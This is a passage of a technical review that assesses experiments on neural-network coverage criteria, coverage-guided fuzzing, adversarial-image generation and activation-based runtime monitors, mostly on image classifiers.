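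They attribute this to the small number of natural errors. That fits LeNet-5, which gets 98.7% of test digits right, but not VGG-19, which gets more than a third of its ImageNet photographs wrong and still had correlations no higher than 0.19. A more general explanation is that random sets of the same size contain nearly the same share of errors. A set of 1,000 inputs should contain about 353 errors for VGG-19, give or take 15, and about 13 for LeNet-5, give or take 4. In the attacked mixtures, by contrast, the share of attacked inputs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The natural sets are therefore open to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues' objection that the number of errors varies too little for coverage to correlate with it.

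A rough calculation, assuming a roughly linear relationship, gives a correlation of only about 0.03 over the natural sets for LeNet-5, even if natural errors affected surprise coverage exactly as attacked digits did, with the same amount of random noise. The measured 0.12 is therefore no evidence that surprise coverage responds less to natural errors than to attacks. For VGG-19, even a criterion that performed as well as surprise coverage did on attacked digits would reach a correlation of only about 0.11.

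The near-zero correlations on natural inputs, which critics of coverage often cite, are therefore weak evidence against it. They show that coverage can't usefully rank random test sets of this kind, but not whether misclassified photographs cover more than correctly classified ones. They are also compatible with the more favourable results that Wang and colleagues obtained for natural errors. A better experiment would separate correctly classified photographs from misclassified ones, then mix them in chosen proportions, as Chen and colleagues did with attacked inputs. ResNet-32 misclassifies nearly 2,900 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-100, enough for sets of 1,000.

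### Counting distinct faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues object to counting errors at all. A test set with ten varied errors may expose more weaknesses than one with fifty misread sevens, which may all have the same cause. In ordinary software, testers want to find many different bugs rather than trigger the same one repeatedly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suspected that redundant errors were the reason neither coverage nor image diversity correlated significantly with the plain error rate in preliminary experiments. The narrow spread of error rates in random sets could also explain the lack of significant correlation.

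To estimate the number of distinct faults, they grouped similar errors:

1. They collected every training and test image that the network misclassified.
2. They ran these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and recorded 512 activations from a late layer as a description of each image's content.
3. They added the correct class and the network's wrong answer to each description.
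4. They compressed the descriptions to fewer dimensions and used a clustering program to find dense groups, leaving out errors that fitted no group.

Each cluster then counts as one fault. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet20 made 1,384 test-set errors, and the method found 177 clusters.

They checked the clusters by retraining two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the remaining 15%. ResNet20 then classified an average of 69% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 30% of the images in other clusters. The other network, which has 12 layers, averaged 67% and 28%. The clusters evidently group errors that the same retraining can fix, but training on some images usually helps with similar ones, so this is only indirect evidence that the errors in each cluster have a single cause.

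The main experiment used 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of six combinations of network and dataset. With seven coverage criteria, this gave 210 correlations between coverage and the number of faults. The study also tested two measures of image diversity, geometric diversity and standard deviation.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
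|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-3 neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Coverage had a significant positive correlation with faults in 18 of 210 cases. If the two were unrelated, chance should produce about five. The excess could point to a weak relationship, but the 210 results aren't independent, because all the criteria were applied to the same test sets. The experiment would also have missed many weak relationships, because with only 60 test sets a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant.

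The results were also unstable across set sizes. For LeNet-1 on MNIST, the correlation between boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 with sets of 100 images and 0.32 with sets of 200, and both were significant. An engineer who changed only the set size would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

### Measuring the images instead of the neurons

Geometric diversity is the clear winner in these experiments, and it doesn't use the network under test at all. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each image by its VGG-16 activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and put the descriptions of a test set S into a matrix V with one row per image. The score is a determinant:

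G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

This score is the square of the volume spanned by the rows. Suppose VGG-16 recorded only two features, one for wheels and one for fur. A truck at (1, 0) and a cat at (0, 1) would score 1. Replacing the truck with a second cat at (0.1, 0.9) would make the two rows point in nearly the same direction and lower the score to 0.01. In practice, the scores become so large that one has to work with their logarithms.

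Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to the tested network's own neurons when they propose replacing NLC's sum of covariances with a determinant. Their determinant needs many tests, whereas geometric diversity is zero if there are more images than features or if two images have identical features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore remove duplicates, and suggest taking features from an earlier layer of VGG-16 when a test set has more images than the late layer has features.

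They first checked that the score measures variety. Starting with sets of 100 images from a single class, they replaced some of the images with ones from a second class, then a third, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features mostly rose too, but it can be higher for two tight groups of near-identical images than for a set in which every image is different, if the groups are far enough apart. Normalised compression distance, which measures variety by how well the images compress together, hardly changed as classes were added and took about an hour to compute for one set of 100 images, so they dropped it.

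The correlations between geometric diversity and faults were consistent but not strong, mostly between 0.25 and 0.39. A correlation of 0.3 means one ranking accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Picking the more diverse of two random test sets would therefore improve the odds of exposing more faults, but the more diverse set would often expose fewer.

The correlation between geometric diversity and faults may also be circular, because the diversity score and the fault count both rely on features from VGG-16. A test set whose images are spread widely in that feature space will tend to reach more clusters, whatever the clusters contain. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by clustering the entire test data, right and wrong answers together, and counting how many of these clusters each set reached. This count had no significant positive correlation with the number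 of faults on either of the two networks they tried, which is reassuring. A more direct check would be to cluster an equally large sample of correctly classified images and see whether geometric diversity predicts how many of those clusters a set reaches just as well. If it did, the correlation with faults would mostly result from using the same features twice.

The diversity score doesn't depend on the network, so an engineer can compute it without access to the network's neurons or training data, which coverage criteria usually require. But this also gives a test set the same diversity for every network, although different networks fail on different images. Diversity can help engineers avoid redundant tests, but it can't be used to find where a particular network is weak.

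### Robustness and mutants

Some researchers hope that coverage reflects robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when someone alters the input slightly. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 100 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Twenty-five were ordinary networks, and the other 75 were copies retrained with adversarial images from one of three attacks. The team measured robustness in two ways. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in the input, so lower is better. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest alteration that could change the answer, so higher is better.

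Dong and colleagues measured coverage on each dataset's standard test set. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29), so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

This result is weak evidence on whether coverage measures the quality of a test set, because Dong and colleagues compared many networks on one test set, while the other studies compared many test sets on one network. The standard test set was not used to train the networks, so there is no obvious reason why reaching more of a network's neurons with it should make that network robust. Coverage also depends on a network's design, and Dong and colleagues' sample mixed 14 designs from four families. The correlations for the GoogLeNet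 family often had the opposite sign to those for the LeNet and VGG families.

Their second comparison is more relevant to engineers who retrain a network on the inputs that testing has found. For each retrained network, they compared the change in robustness with the change in coverage from adding adversarial images to the test set. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and top-k coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. They fairly conclude that retraining on inputs that raise coverage doesn't necessarily make a network more robust. But they didn't compare equally large sets of training images that differed mainly in coverage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of coverage.

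Researchers can also use mutants to check whether test sets with higher coverage expose more seeded faults, which is closer to the comparison Inozemtseva and Holmes made for Java programs. However, training a neural network is partly random. Dong and colleagues point out that retraining can produce a rather different network, so a mutant made by retraining may give different outputs for some inputs by chance alone. A careful study would train the original and the mutant several times and look for differences larger than the usual variation between runs.

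These measures can disagree even about the same test set. If the poisoned network from Usman and colleagues' experiment classifies 1,000 handwritten threes with a white square in the corner as sevens, the error rate is 100%, but the set has exposed only one fault. If the network classifies 1,000 varied digits correctly but only by a narrow margin, the error rate and the fault count are both zero. A small change to the network could still alter many of the answers, so the set may be good at exposing mutants. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the altered images exposed about as many mutants as the originals, although they caused no new errors. Robustness, unlike the other measures, is a property of the network and does not depend on which test set the engineer uses.

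No single criterion could track all of these kinds of test quality at once. Likelihood-based surprise coverage tracked the share of attacked inputs well on five of Chen and colleagues' networks, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that it predicted distinct natural faults poorly. An engineer who reads that a criterion "correlates with test quality" needs to know which kind of quality the researchers measured.

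### Mostly small networks and handwritten digits

The choice of networks and data also matters. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 64 used MNIST and 50 used a LeNet network. Both date from the 1990s, and reading MNIST's handwritten digits is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition.

Computing time is one reason for the choice. Dong and colleagues computed all their measurements for the LeNet family on MNIST in less than half an hour of GPU time, but needed 1,350 hours for the ResNet family on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' experiments ran for more than six months on a workstation.

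Results on MNIST can be misleading about harder tasks. In Chen and colleagues' study, likelihood-based surprise coverage had a correlation of at least 0.91 for every attack on LeNet-5 but at most 0.19 on the two ImageNet networks. The method compares each input with training examples of the class that the network predicts, and they suggest that it therefore works less well when the network is often wrong, which is also when testing is most needed.

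## Experiments that generate inputs to raise coverage

Correlation studies measure the coverage of existing test sets, whereas coverage-guided generation uses coverage to create tests. Researchers can therefore test more directly whether coverage is useful, by running the same search with and without it and comparing the errors found.

### How the search works

The method comes from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it a stream of altered inputs. Odena and colleagues (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, were as far as they knew the first to try coverage-guided fuzzing on neural networks. A typical search goes like this:

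1. The engineer puts inputs that the network handles correctly, known as seeds, in a queue.
2. The program chooses a seed and alters it, for example by brightening or blurring a photograph.
3. It runs the network on the altered version and checks the output. If the output is wrong, it records an error.
4. If the altered version raises coverage, the program adds it to the queue, so that it can alter it again later. Otherwise it discards it.
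5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a set number of rounds.

Programs differ in whether they keep altering an input that has caused an error. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) removes misclassified images from the queue. The standard search described in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps an input for further alteration if it raises coverage or makes the network violate a required property.

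Step 3 has to work without a person labelling every altered image. One way is to compare several networks, as *DeepXplore* does. Another is to check a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that should hold between a network's outputs for the original and altered images. For instance, a road bends the same way in fog as in sunshine, so a driving network should choose nearly the same steering angle for both. The second method needs only one network, but it fails if the alteration is so strong that nobody could tell where the road goes.

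In step 3, the program finds errors by checking outputs, and it records an error whether or not the image raised coverage. Coverage only affects which images the program alters next.

In the four-neuron network, suppose the queue holds tests 1 and 2, and the program brightens test 2 until the image produces the activations of test 3. Boundary coverage rises from 0% to 12.5%, so a search guided by it would keep the image and might blur it later. A search guided by neuron coverage with a threshold of 2 would discard the image, because tests 1 and 2 have already brought coverage to 100%. It would never keep any new image and would keep altering only the original seeds.

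### What the early tools found

*DeepXplore* does not alter images at random. It calculates which changes to the pixels would increase a combined objective:

disagreement between the networks + λ × activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet

The weight λ sets how much coverage counts in the search. Pei and colleagues used this method to find thousands of errors in their fifteen networks. They also ran the search on handwritten digits with λ at zero. Compared with that run, including the coverage term raised neuron coverage slightly and produced images that differed more from their seeds, but it found fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile, because many of the extra disagreements found without the term could have the same cause.

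However, the experiment measured diversity as the average distance between each altered image and its seed. If a search brightened every image strongly, all the results would be far from their seeds but altered in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the coverage term led to bigger changes, but it is weaker evidence that the term led to more varied errors.

Tian and colleagues (2018) built DeepTest to test driving networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest's method as a greedy search for combinations of image transformations that raise neuron coverage. Tian and colleagues checked the networks' steering angles with metamorphic relations and reported thousands of errors in conditions such as rain and fog.

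DeepHunter, by Xie and colleagues (2019), is a general-purpose fuzzer that works with neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria. It rejects alterations that would change what a person sees in the image. It also favours seeds it has altered less often, reusing a seed altered g times with probability 1 − g/γ, down to a fixed minimum. With γ at 20 and a minimum of 0.2, the probability is 0.75 after five alterations and 0.2 after sixteen or more. TensorFuzz instead favours the newest images. By default it draws from the five most recent additions to the queue and one other chosen at random. According to Vekariya and colleagues, DeepHunter's rule did better than random choice at increasing coverage and finding varied failures.

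These tools showed that networks of the time made many mistakes on altered images. They showed much less about coverage, because fog and darkness cause mistakes however the program picks its images. Some of the mistakes were also doubtful. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, many driving scenes turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. Nobody can steer by a blank image, so a wrong angle there is weak evidence of a fault in the network.

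### Attacks that also spread the activations

Harel-Canada and colleagues started from two attacks that already fool networks, Carlini–Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a term meant to increase neuron coverage. For CW, the program looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

c × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σ over layers of D(activations in the layer, uniform)

L falls as the attack gets closer to succeeding, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how unevenly activation is spread over a layer's neurons and is zero if they are all equally active. Minimising D pulls every neuron's activation towards the layer's average, which tends to activate the inactive ones. The weights c and λ set the balance between the three goals.

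The term stands in for neuron coverage, which would have been too slow to use directly. In a 2019 thesis on the same work, Harel-Canada reports that computing neuron coverage took between 1 and 94 seconds, depending on the network, and an attack needs thousands of steps. On average, the substitute raised coverage with a threshold of 0.2 by about 17% of its starting value. But for DAVE-2, a driving network, coverage with a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

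The team used four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two driving networks. Each test set began as 100 images, with every class equally represented. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying the attack's own settings, the layer that the term acted on, and λ, which was either zero or a power of ten from 1 to 100,000. For each network, attack and coverage threshold, they correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the test sets, looking for strong positive correlations of 0.7 or more.

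| Property | Strong correlations in the hoped-for direction | Correlations in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 |
| Balance among predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 |

Both strong correlations with attack success came from one digit classifier under the CW attack. Eight of the 64 correlations are undefined, probably because the attack was equally successful on every test set in the group. The other results were inconsistent. Five of the eight correlations for ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 classifier, were between 0.52 and 0.59, but DenseNet121, trained on the same photographs, had one of −0.83.

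According to the paper's abstract, higher neuron coverage "leads to fewer defects detected". The averages give little support to this claim. Across the networks, the average correlation for CW was −0.38 with a threshold of zero and between 0.06 and 0.09 with the three higher thresholds. For PGD, all four averages were between −0.08 and 0.10. Apart from the −0.38, these averages suggest no consistent relationship rather than a harmful one.

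### Coverage or the added term?

The negative correlations are also hard to attribute to coverage, because the program minimises a single total, and giving more weight to spreading activations reduces the relative weight on fooling the network. The attack's average success rate fell steadily as the weight on spreading activations increased.

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
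| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

Almost any extra goal would probably have a similar effect. If the program also had to make every image greener, it would presumably fool the network less often, and the researchers would find a negative correlation between greenness and attack success. That correlation would not show that green images are bad tests. A proper control would add a term that interferes with the attack to the same degree but does not affect coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues had no such control, though they point out that the coverage term need not reduce attack success, since about 23% of their test sets fooled the network on every image.

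The design could also have produced positive correlations. The PGD test sets used three limits on how much a pixel could change. A higher limit makes an attack more likely to succeed and gives the added term more room to raise coverage, so success and coverage could rise together even if neither affects the other. Each correlation combined test sets with different limits, layers and weights, so these influences may partly cancel out. This might explain why the average correlations are near zero even though success fell by almost half as λ increased.

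The study is therefore good evidence that an engineer can't rely on a search for higher neuron coverage to produce more errors, though it does little to show that higher coverage prevents a search from finding them. In their introduction, Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise describe the result as a lack of correlation, not causation. They don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they object to making it the sole objective of a search. They studied only neuron coverage, so boundary coverage and the surprise criteria could behave differently.

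### Natural images and balanced predictions

Errors on images that could never occur are of little use to an engineer, so Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how natural the altered images were, using two scores developed for computer-generated pictures. The Inception Score is high if a separate image classifier recognises each picture confidently and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance is low if the altered set and the original set produce similar activations in that classifier. The team left out handwritten digits, for which neither score makes much sense.

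In one pair of test sets for ResNet56, neuron coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the Fréchet distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the second set looks worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that the distance "invariably" increased with coverage, but 8 of the 32 correlations they list have the opposite sign. More than half of the naturalness results for PGD were not statistically significant, which they attribute to PGD's strict limit on changing pixels. Overall, images still tended to become less natural as coverage rose. The added term could be responsible, as with attack success, because a program with an additional goal may have to change the image more.

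The third property is the balance of the network's answers. The test sets began with equal numbers of each class, and if the network calls every altered image a "truck", the set has exercised only a small part of its behaviour. The researchers used Pielou's evenness score:

evenness = −Σ over classes of p × log p / log(number of classes)

Here p is the share of predictions that go to a class. The score is 1 if every class gets the same share and 0 if one class gets all of them. The paper concludes that raising neuron coverage skews the predictions, but this is the weakest of its three claims. Averaged over the networks, the correlation between coverage and balance was positive for both attacks at all four thresholds, but never exceeded 0.35.

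The claim rests mainly on one demonstration. On one digit classifier, images of eights activated more neurons than images of most other digits, and sixes activated the fewest. The team altered 300 digits, 30 of each kind, to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered digits as eights. The easiest way to activate more neurons may be to make every digit look more like an eight, which would explain the result. This example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

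The paper reports an evenness of 0.26 for this set, which can't be right. If one class gets 45% of the predictions, the score can't be lower than 0.30, and it is that low only when all the other predictions go to a single class. The thesis gives 0.74 for the same experiment, so the paper seems to have reported one minus the score. The predictions were skewed, but much less than 0.26 suggests.

### Removing coverage from the search

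*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2022) compared coverage-guided searches with gradient-based attacks, the family that includes PGD. The attacks were more effective at finding failures, so they are the better choice when that is the only goal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the two methods also alter images differently and the attacks search directly for wrong answers.

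Yang and colleagues also report that retraining a network on images from the attacks did not fix the failures that coverage-guided searches had found. The searches evidently find some failures of a different kind from those the attacks find, but this doesn't show that coverage guidance is the reason.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tested whether coverage makes retraining more useful, for a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They used YOLOv3, a detector that draws a box around each person, and scored it by mean average precision, which rises as the boxes match the real people better. They altered images with changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, and with an adversarial attack. They then counted an altered image as a bug in two ways:

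- The score on the altered image had to fall to a set fraction of the score on the original, or lower.
- The score had to fall in the same way, and the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original.

For the second definition, Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. They added the bugs to the 10,000 training images and retrained the detector with the same settings. Retraining improved precision by an average of 26% to 64% relative to the original detector, depending on the kind of alteration. But they found no evidence that requiring higher coverage made the detector more robust.

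This test is fairly direct because the rest of the procedure stays the same, but it has two weaknesses. First, the coverage condition can only reduce the number of images that qualify as bugs, so having fewer images could offset any benefit of choosing better ones. Second, the condition compares each altered image only with its original, and an altered image can activate more neurons than its original without activating any that other images haven't already activated. The experiment is therefore better evidence about images with high coverage than about images that add coverage to a test set.

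### Evidence in favour of guidance

Yuan and colleagues report the most favourable results. They used their own criterion, NLC, to guide how they altered inputs, and report that it exposed more errors than older criteria did, and that these errors were more varied and of better quality. Kim and colleagues, who reject much of the other evidence for NLC, accept the design of this experiment.

NLC's theoretical flaws also matter less here, because a search only needs a signal for choosing which image to alter next, not a total that engineers can compare between test sets. NLC has no maximum, so it can keep providing that signal after neuron coverage has reached 100%. But its success may have little to do with covering the inside of the network. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplies most of NLC's total, so a search guided by NLC mainly favours images that spread out the activations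 closest to the network's answer. Such images would produce varied answers, many of them wrong. One could check this explanation by guiding a search with the spread of the last layer alone and seeing whether it does just as well.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran the comparison with and without guidance on the language models BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which date from 2018 to 2023 and are small by current standards. The program made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, they counted the altered texts that changed the model's answer. For writing tasks, they measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text.

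| Guidance | Errors among 10,000 altered texts | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

Neuron coverage added only 15 errors, a negligible difference given that two unguided runs of this size would often differ by 50 through chance alone. Boundary coverage added 226, and the combination added 456, an increase of more than a quarter. Ren and colleagues suggest that each criterion gives a weak signal, which the search strengthens by repeatedly building on it, and that the three criteria complement one another.

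The second part of that explanation is doubtful. Every target of strong activation coverage is also a target of boundary coverage, so a text that raises strong activation coverage must also raise boundary coverage. Adding strong activation coverage to the combination should therefore not make the program keep any more texts.

Repeated alteration is a simpler explanation for the whole pattern. The guided searches put altered texts back in the queue and can alter them again, whereas the unguided search appears to alter only the 1,000 originals. Replacing three words with synonyms is more likely to change the model's answer than replacing one. The combined search keeps a text if it raises coverage on any of the criteria, so it probably keeps the most texts and accumulates the most alterations. It would then find the most errors even if coverage were unrelated to errors. A fairer control would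 keep altered texts at random, at the same rate as the guided search. Without one, the extra 456 errors could come from coverage, from repeated alteration or from both.

### The choice of criterion and the choice of seed

Vekariya and colleagues ran 84 searches, one for each combination of seven coverage criteria, three rules for choosing seeds and four image datasets. They didn't include a search without coverage guidance, so the experiment can compare criteria but can't show whether guidance helps. They retrained each network on the misclassified images from one search and tested it on misclassified images from the others. Average accuracy rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and the gain was similar for every criterion. The size of the gain is less surprising given that the test used only images the original network had misclassified.

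One of the seven criteria was latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which measures how far images lie from the average activations of their class near the end of the network. On all four datasets, searches guided by LSCD reached higher neuron coverage than searches guided by neuron coverage itself. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the LSCD search reached 66.2% neuron coverage, compared with 63.1% for the search guided by neuron coverage. The LSCD search also reached higher k-multisection coverage (79.8%) than the search guided by that criterion (75.8%). These figures describe the misclassified images that each search produced, so a search that produced more of them could have had an advantage. Still, they suggest that the criteria steered the searches only weakly and that most of the rise in coverage came from the alterations.

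The rule for choosing seeds made a much bigger difference. Vekariya and colleagues' own rule stops the program from reusing an original image after it has altered that image and its descendants about 100 times. With this rule, an average of 78% of the original images led to at least one error, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's rule and 7% under TensorFuzz's. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on altered images by 84 percentage points with the new rule, 77 with DeepHunter's and 24 with TensorFuzz's. The networks retrained on TensorFuzz's narrow selection also lost about 43 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs. An engineer can spread the alterations over more seeds without measuring coverage.

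Measuring coverage also takes time that the program could spend altering more images. On CIFAR-100, the search guided by k-multisection coverage took six and a half days, while the one guided by LSCD took about two hours for the same 15,000 rounds. Ren and colleagues gave each search the same number of altered texts, which ignores the time spent measuring coverage. If they had given each search the same amount of time, the unguided search could have altered more texts and might have made up some or all of the difference.

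## Experiments that use activation patterns to flag single inputs

Engineers who run a deep learning system in a car or a web service want to know whether to trust its answer to each new input. The coverage of a test set doesn't show this, so some researchers have adapted the coverage criteria to single inputs. They record which activation states the network reaches on data they trust, then check whether each new input reaches a state outside that fixed record.

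### A monitor that runs alongside the network

Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, built a monitor of this kind for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. The engineer collects a trusted set, made up of the training images that the network classifies correctly with a score above 0.9 out of 1.
2. A program runs the trusted set through the network and stores a summary of the activations for each class, known as the class's signature.
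3. In operation, the network classifies a new image, and the monitor compares the image's activations with the signature of the class that the network chose.
4. The monitor converts the mismatches into a confidence between 0 and 1, and rejects the network's answer if the confidence is below 0.5.

In the simplest version, single-range coverage, the signature contains each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the trusted images of that class. If η neurons fall outside their ranges and τ is the threshold for the class, then:

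confidence = 2^(−η/τ)

Confidence is 0.5 when the number of out-of-range neurons, η, equals the threshold, τ. In one demonstration with a threshold of 10, an ordinary handwritten 8 had two neurons out of range, which gave a confidence of 0.87. A digit altered by an attack, which the network misread as a 6, had 63 neurons out of range and a confidence of 0.01.

In the four-neuron network, separate ranges for each class can flag an input that boundary coverage misses. On the two training cats, A is always 0 and D never exceeds 2. Test 1, which the network classifies as a cat, has activations of 1 in A and 2.5 in D, so both neurons are out of range. With a threshold of 1, the confidence is 0.25 and the monitor rejects the answer. Test 1 added nothing to boundary coverage because both values are ordinary for trucks. Test 3, which the network classifies as a truck, has only A out of range. Its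 confidence is 0.5 and the monitor narrowly accepts the answer, even though A reached 7. Two photographs per class are far too few for a real signature, but a signature built from more photographs would also ignore how far a neuron is outside its range.

Rossolini and colleagues tried three other ways of comparing activations:

- **Multi-range coverage** splits each neuron's range into 16 or 32 sections and records the share of trusted images that fall in each. A neuron outside its range adds 1 to the mismatch total. A neuron inside adds 1 minus its section's share.
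- **Nearest-neighbour coverage** stores the activations of every trusted image. For each layer, it finds the 75 stored images closest to the new one and counts how many belong to the class that the network chose. More matches should mean higher confidence, although the printed formula has confidence fall as matches rise, which must be a slip.
- **Neuron rank coverage** records how often each neuron is among the most active in its part of the layer. It performed so poorly that they moved it to an appendix and gave no detection rates.

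### What the monitor caught

They tested the monitor on two small networks, one for MNIST digits and one for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. The attacked images came from seven versions of the FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks. The "out-of-distribution" images were training images that a program had distorted until most were unrecognisable, though the network still gave them a score of at least 0.99 for some class. They compared the monitor with two existing detectors, VisionGuard and Feature Squeezing, which alter an image slightly and check whether the network's output changes.

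| Method | Digits: attacked images caught | Digits: distorted images caught | Digits: safe images accepted | Clothes: attacked images caught | Clothes: distorted images caught | Clothes: safe images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-range | 96.8–100% | 100% | 99.1% | 81.3–98.6% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Multi-range, 32 sections | 86.1–99.4% | 100% | 95.1% | 82.9–95.2% | 100% | 89.2% |
| Multi-range, 16 sections | 81.5–98.9% | 100% | 91.9% | 78.9–94.3% | 100% | 85.1% |
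| Nearest-neighbour | 94.1–97.0% | 34.6% | 95.5% | 83.1–93.5% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
| VisionGuard | 81.0–100% | 0% | 92.5% | 16.1–99.7% | 0% | 67.1% |
| Feature Squeezing | 87.0–98.9% | 0% | 93.8% | 23.9–100% | 0% | 73.2% |

The simplest method did best on digits. Extra detail may hurt multi-range coverage because of how it adds up mismatches. If a neuron's trusted activations are spread evenly over 32 sections, an ordinary activation adds 0.97 to the total, almost as much as one outside the range. Hundreds of irrelevant neurons can then obscure the few that matter.

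Single-range coverage also needed the least time and space of the monitor's methods. It added 22.9% to the clothes classifier's running time, and its signatures took up about 1.3 megabytes. Nearest-neighbour coverage added 1,188% and took up about 3.4 gigabytes, though the team ran it on different hardware and software, so the times aren't strictly comparable. Restricting it to the last monitored layer cut the extra time to 255% with no loss of detection. VisionGuard and Feature Squeezing added 138% and 237%, because they run the network several times for each image.

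These detection rates are probably higher than an engineer would see in practice. Rossolini and colleagues set the thresholds using examples of the same attacks they later tested, except for the distorted images. More importantly, the safe images were all ones the network had classified correctly with a score above 0.9. The experiment excluded the roughly 9% of ordinary test images that the clothes classifier gets wrong. It also excluded images the classifier gets right with less certainty, which could well cause more false alarms.

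Rossolini and colleagues write that earlier studies finding little correlation between coverage and adversarial inputs don't apply to their monitor, because it has a different purpose. This is fair, since Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage contain more successful attacks. Even if they don't, an attacked image can produce very different activations from a normal one. For the same reason, a good monitor is not evidence that raising a test set's coverage finds more errors.

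### Surprise scores and AUROC

A detection rate depends on where the engineer sets the threshold, which makes detectors hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half.

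Suppose two bad inputs score 7 and 3, and three good ones score 4, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a bad input with a good one, and the bad input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets about 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested surprise adequacy as a detector of adversarial images. For each of five attacks, they trained a logistic regression model to separate 1,000 ordinary images from 1,000 attacked ones by their surprise scores, then tested it on 9,000 of each. With the distance-based score over all neurons, the AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.4% on MNIST and lower on CIFAR-10.

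| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Distance-based score, all neurons | Best single layer, either score | Worst single layer, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 93.3% | 59.3% |
| BIM-A | 72.9% | 71.4% | 51.9% |
| BIM-B | 71.7% | 99.8% | 61.6% |
| JSMA | 89.0% | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| CW | 92.8% | 94.5% | 56.2% |

The best results overstate how well detection would work in practice, because an engineer has to choose a layer before knowing which attack will come. The layer and score that reached 99.8% on BIM-B reached only 51.9% on BIM-A, little better than guessing. BIM-B pushes the activations further than BIM-A does, and the detector in that layer evidently responded to this difference, as boundary coverage did with the same two attacks.

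An AUROC can also fall well below 50%. In the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, CW images had lower likelihood-based surprise scores than ordinary digits, and the AUROC was 38.0%. Flagging the images with the lowest scores would have given an AUROC of 62%, but an engineer would have had no reason to try that in advance.

### Neuron Activation Coverage and unfamiliar images

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, set out to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images rather than attacks. Their method, NAC, gives each neuron a coverage score for each image:

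1. It multiplies the neuron's activation by a gradient that reflects how strongly the neuron influences the output and how confident the network is. A steep S-shaped function then turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the neuron's state.
2. It runs a sample of training images through the network and builds a histogram of each neuron's states.
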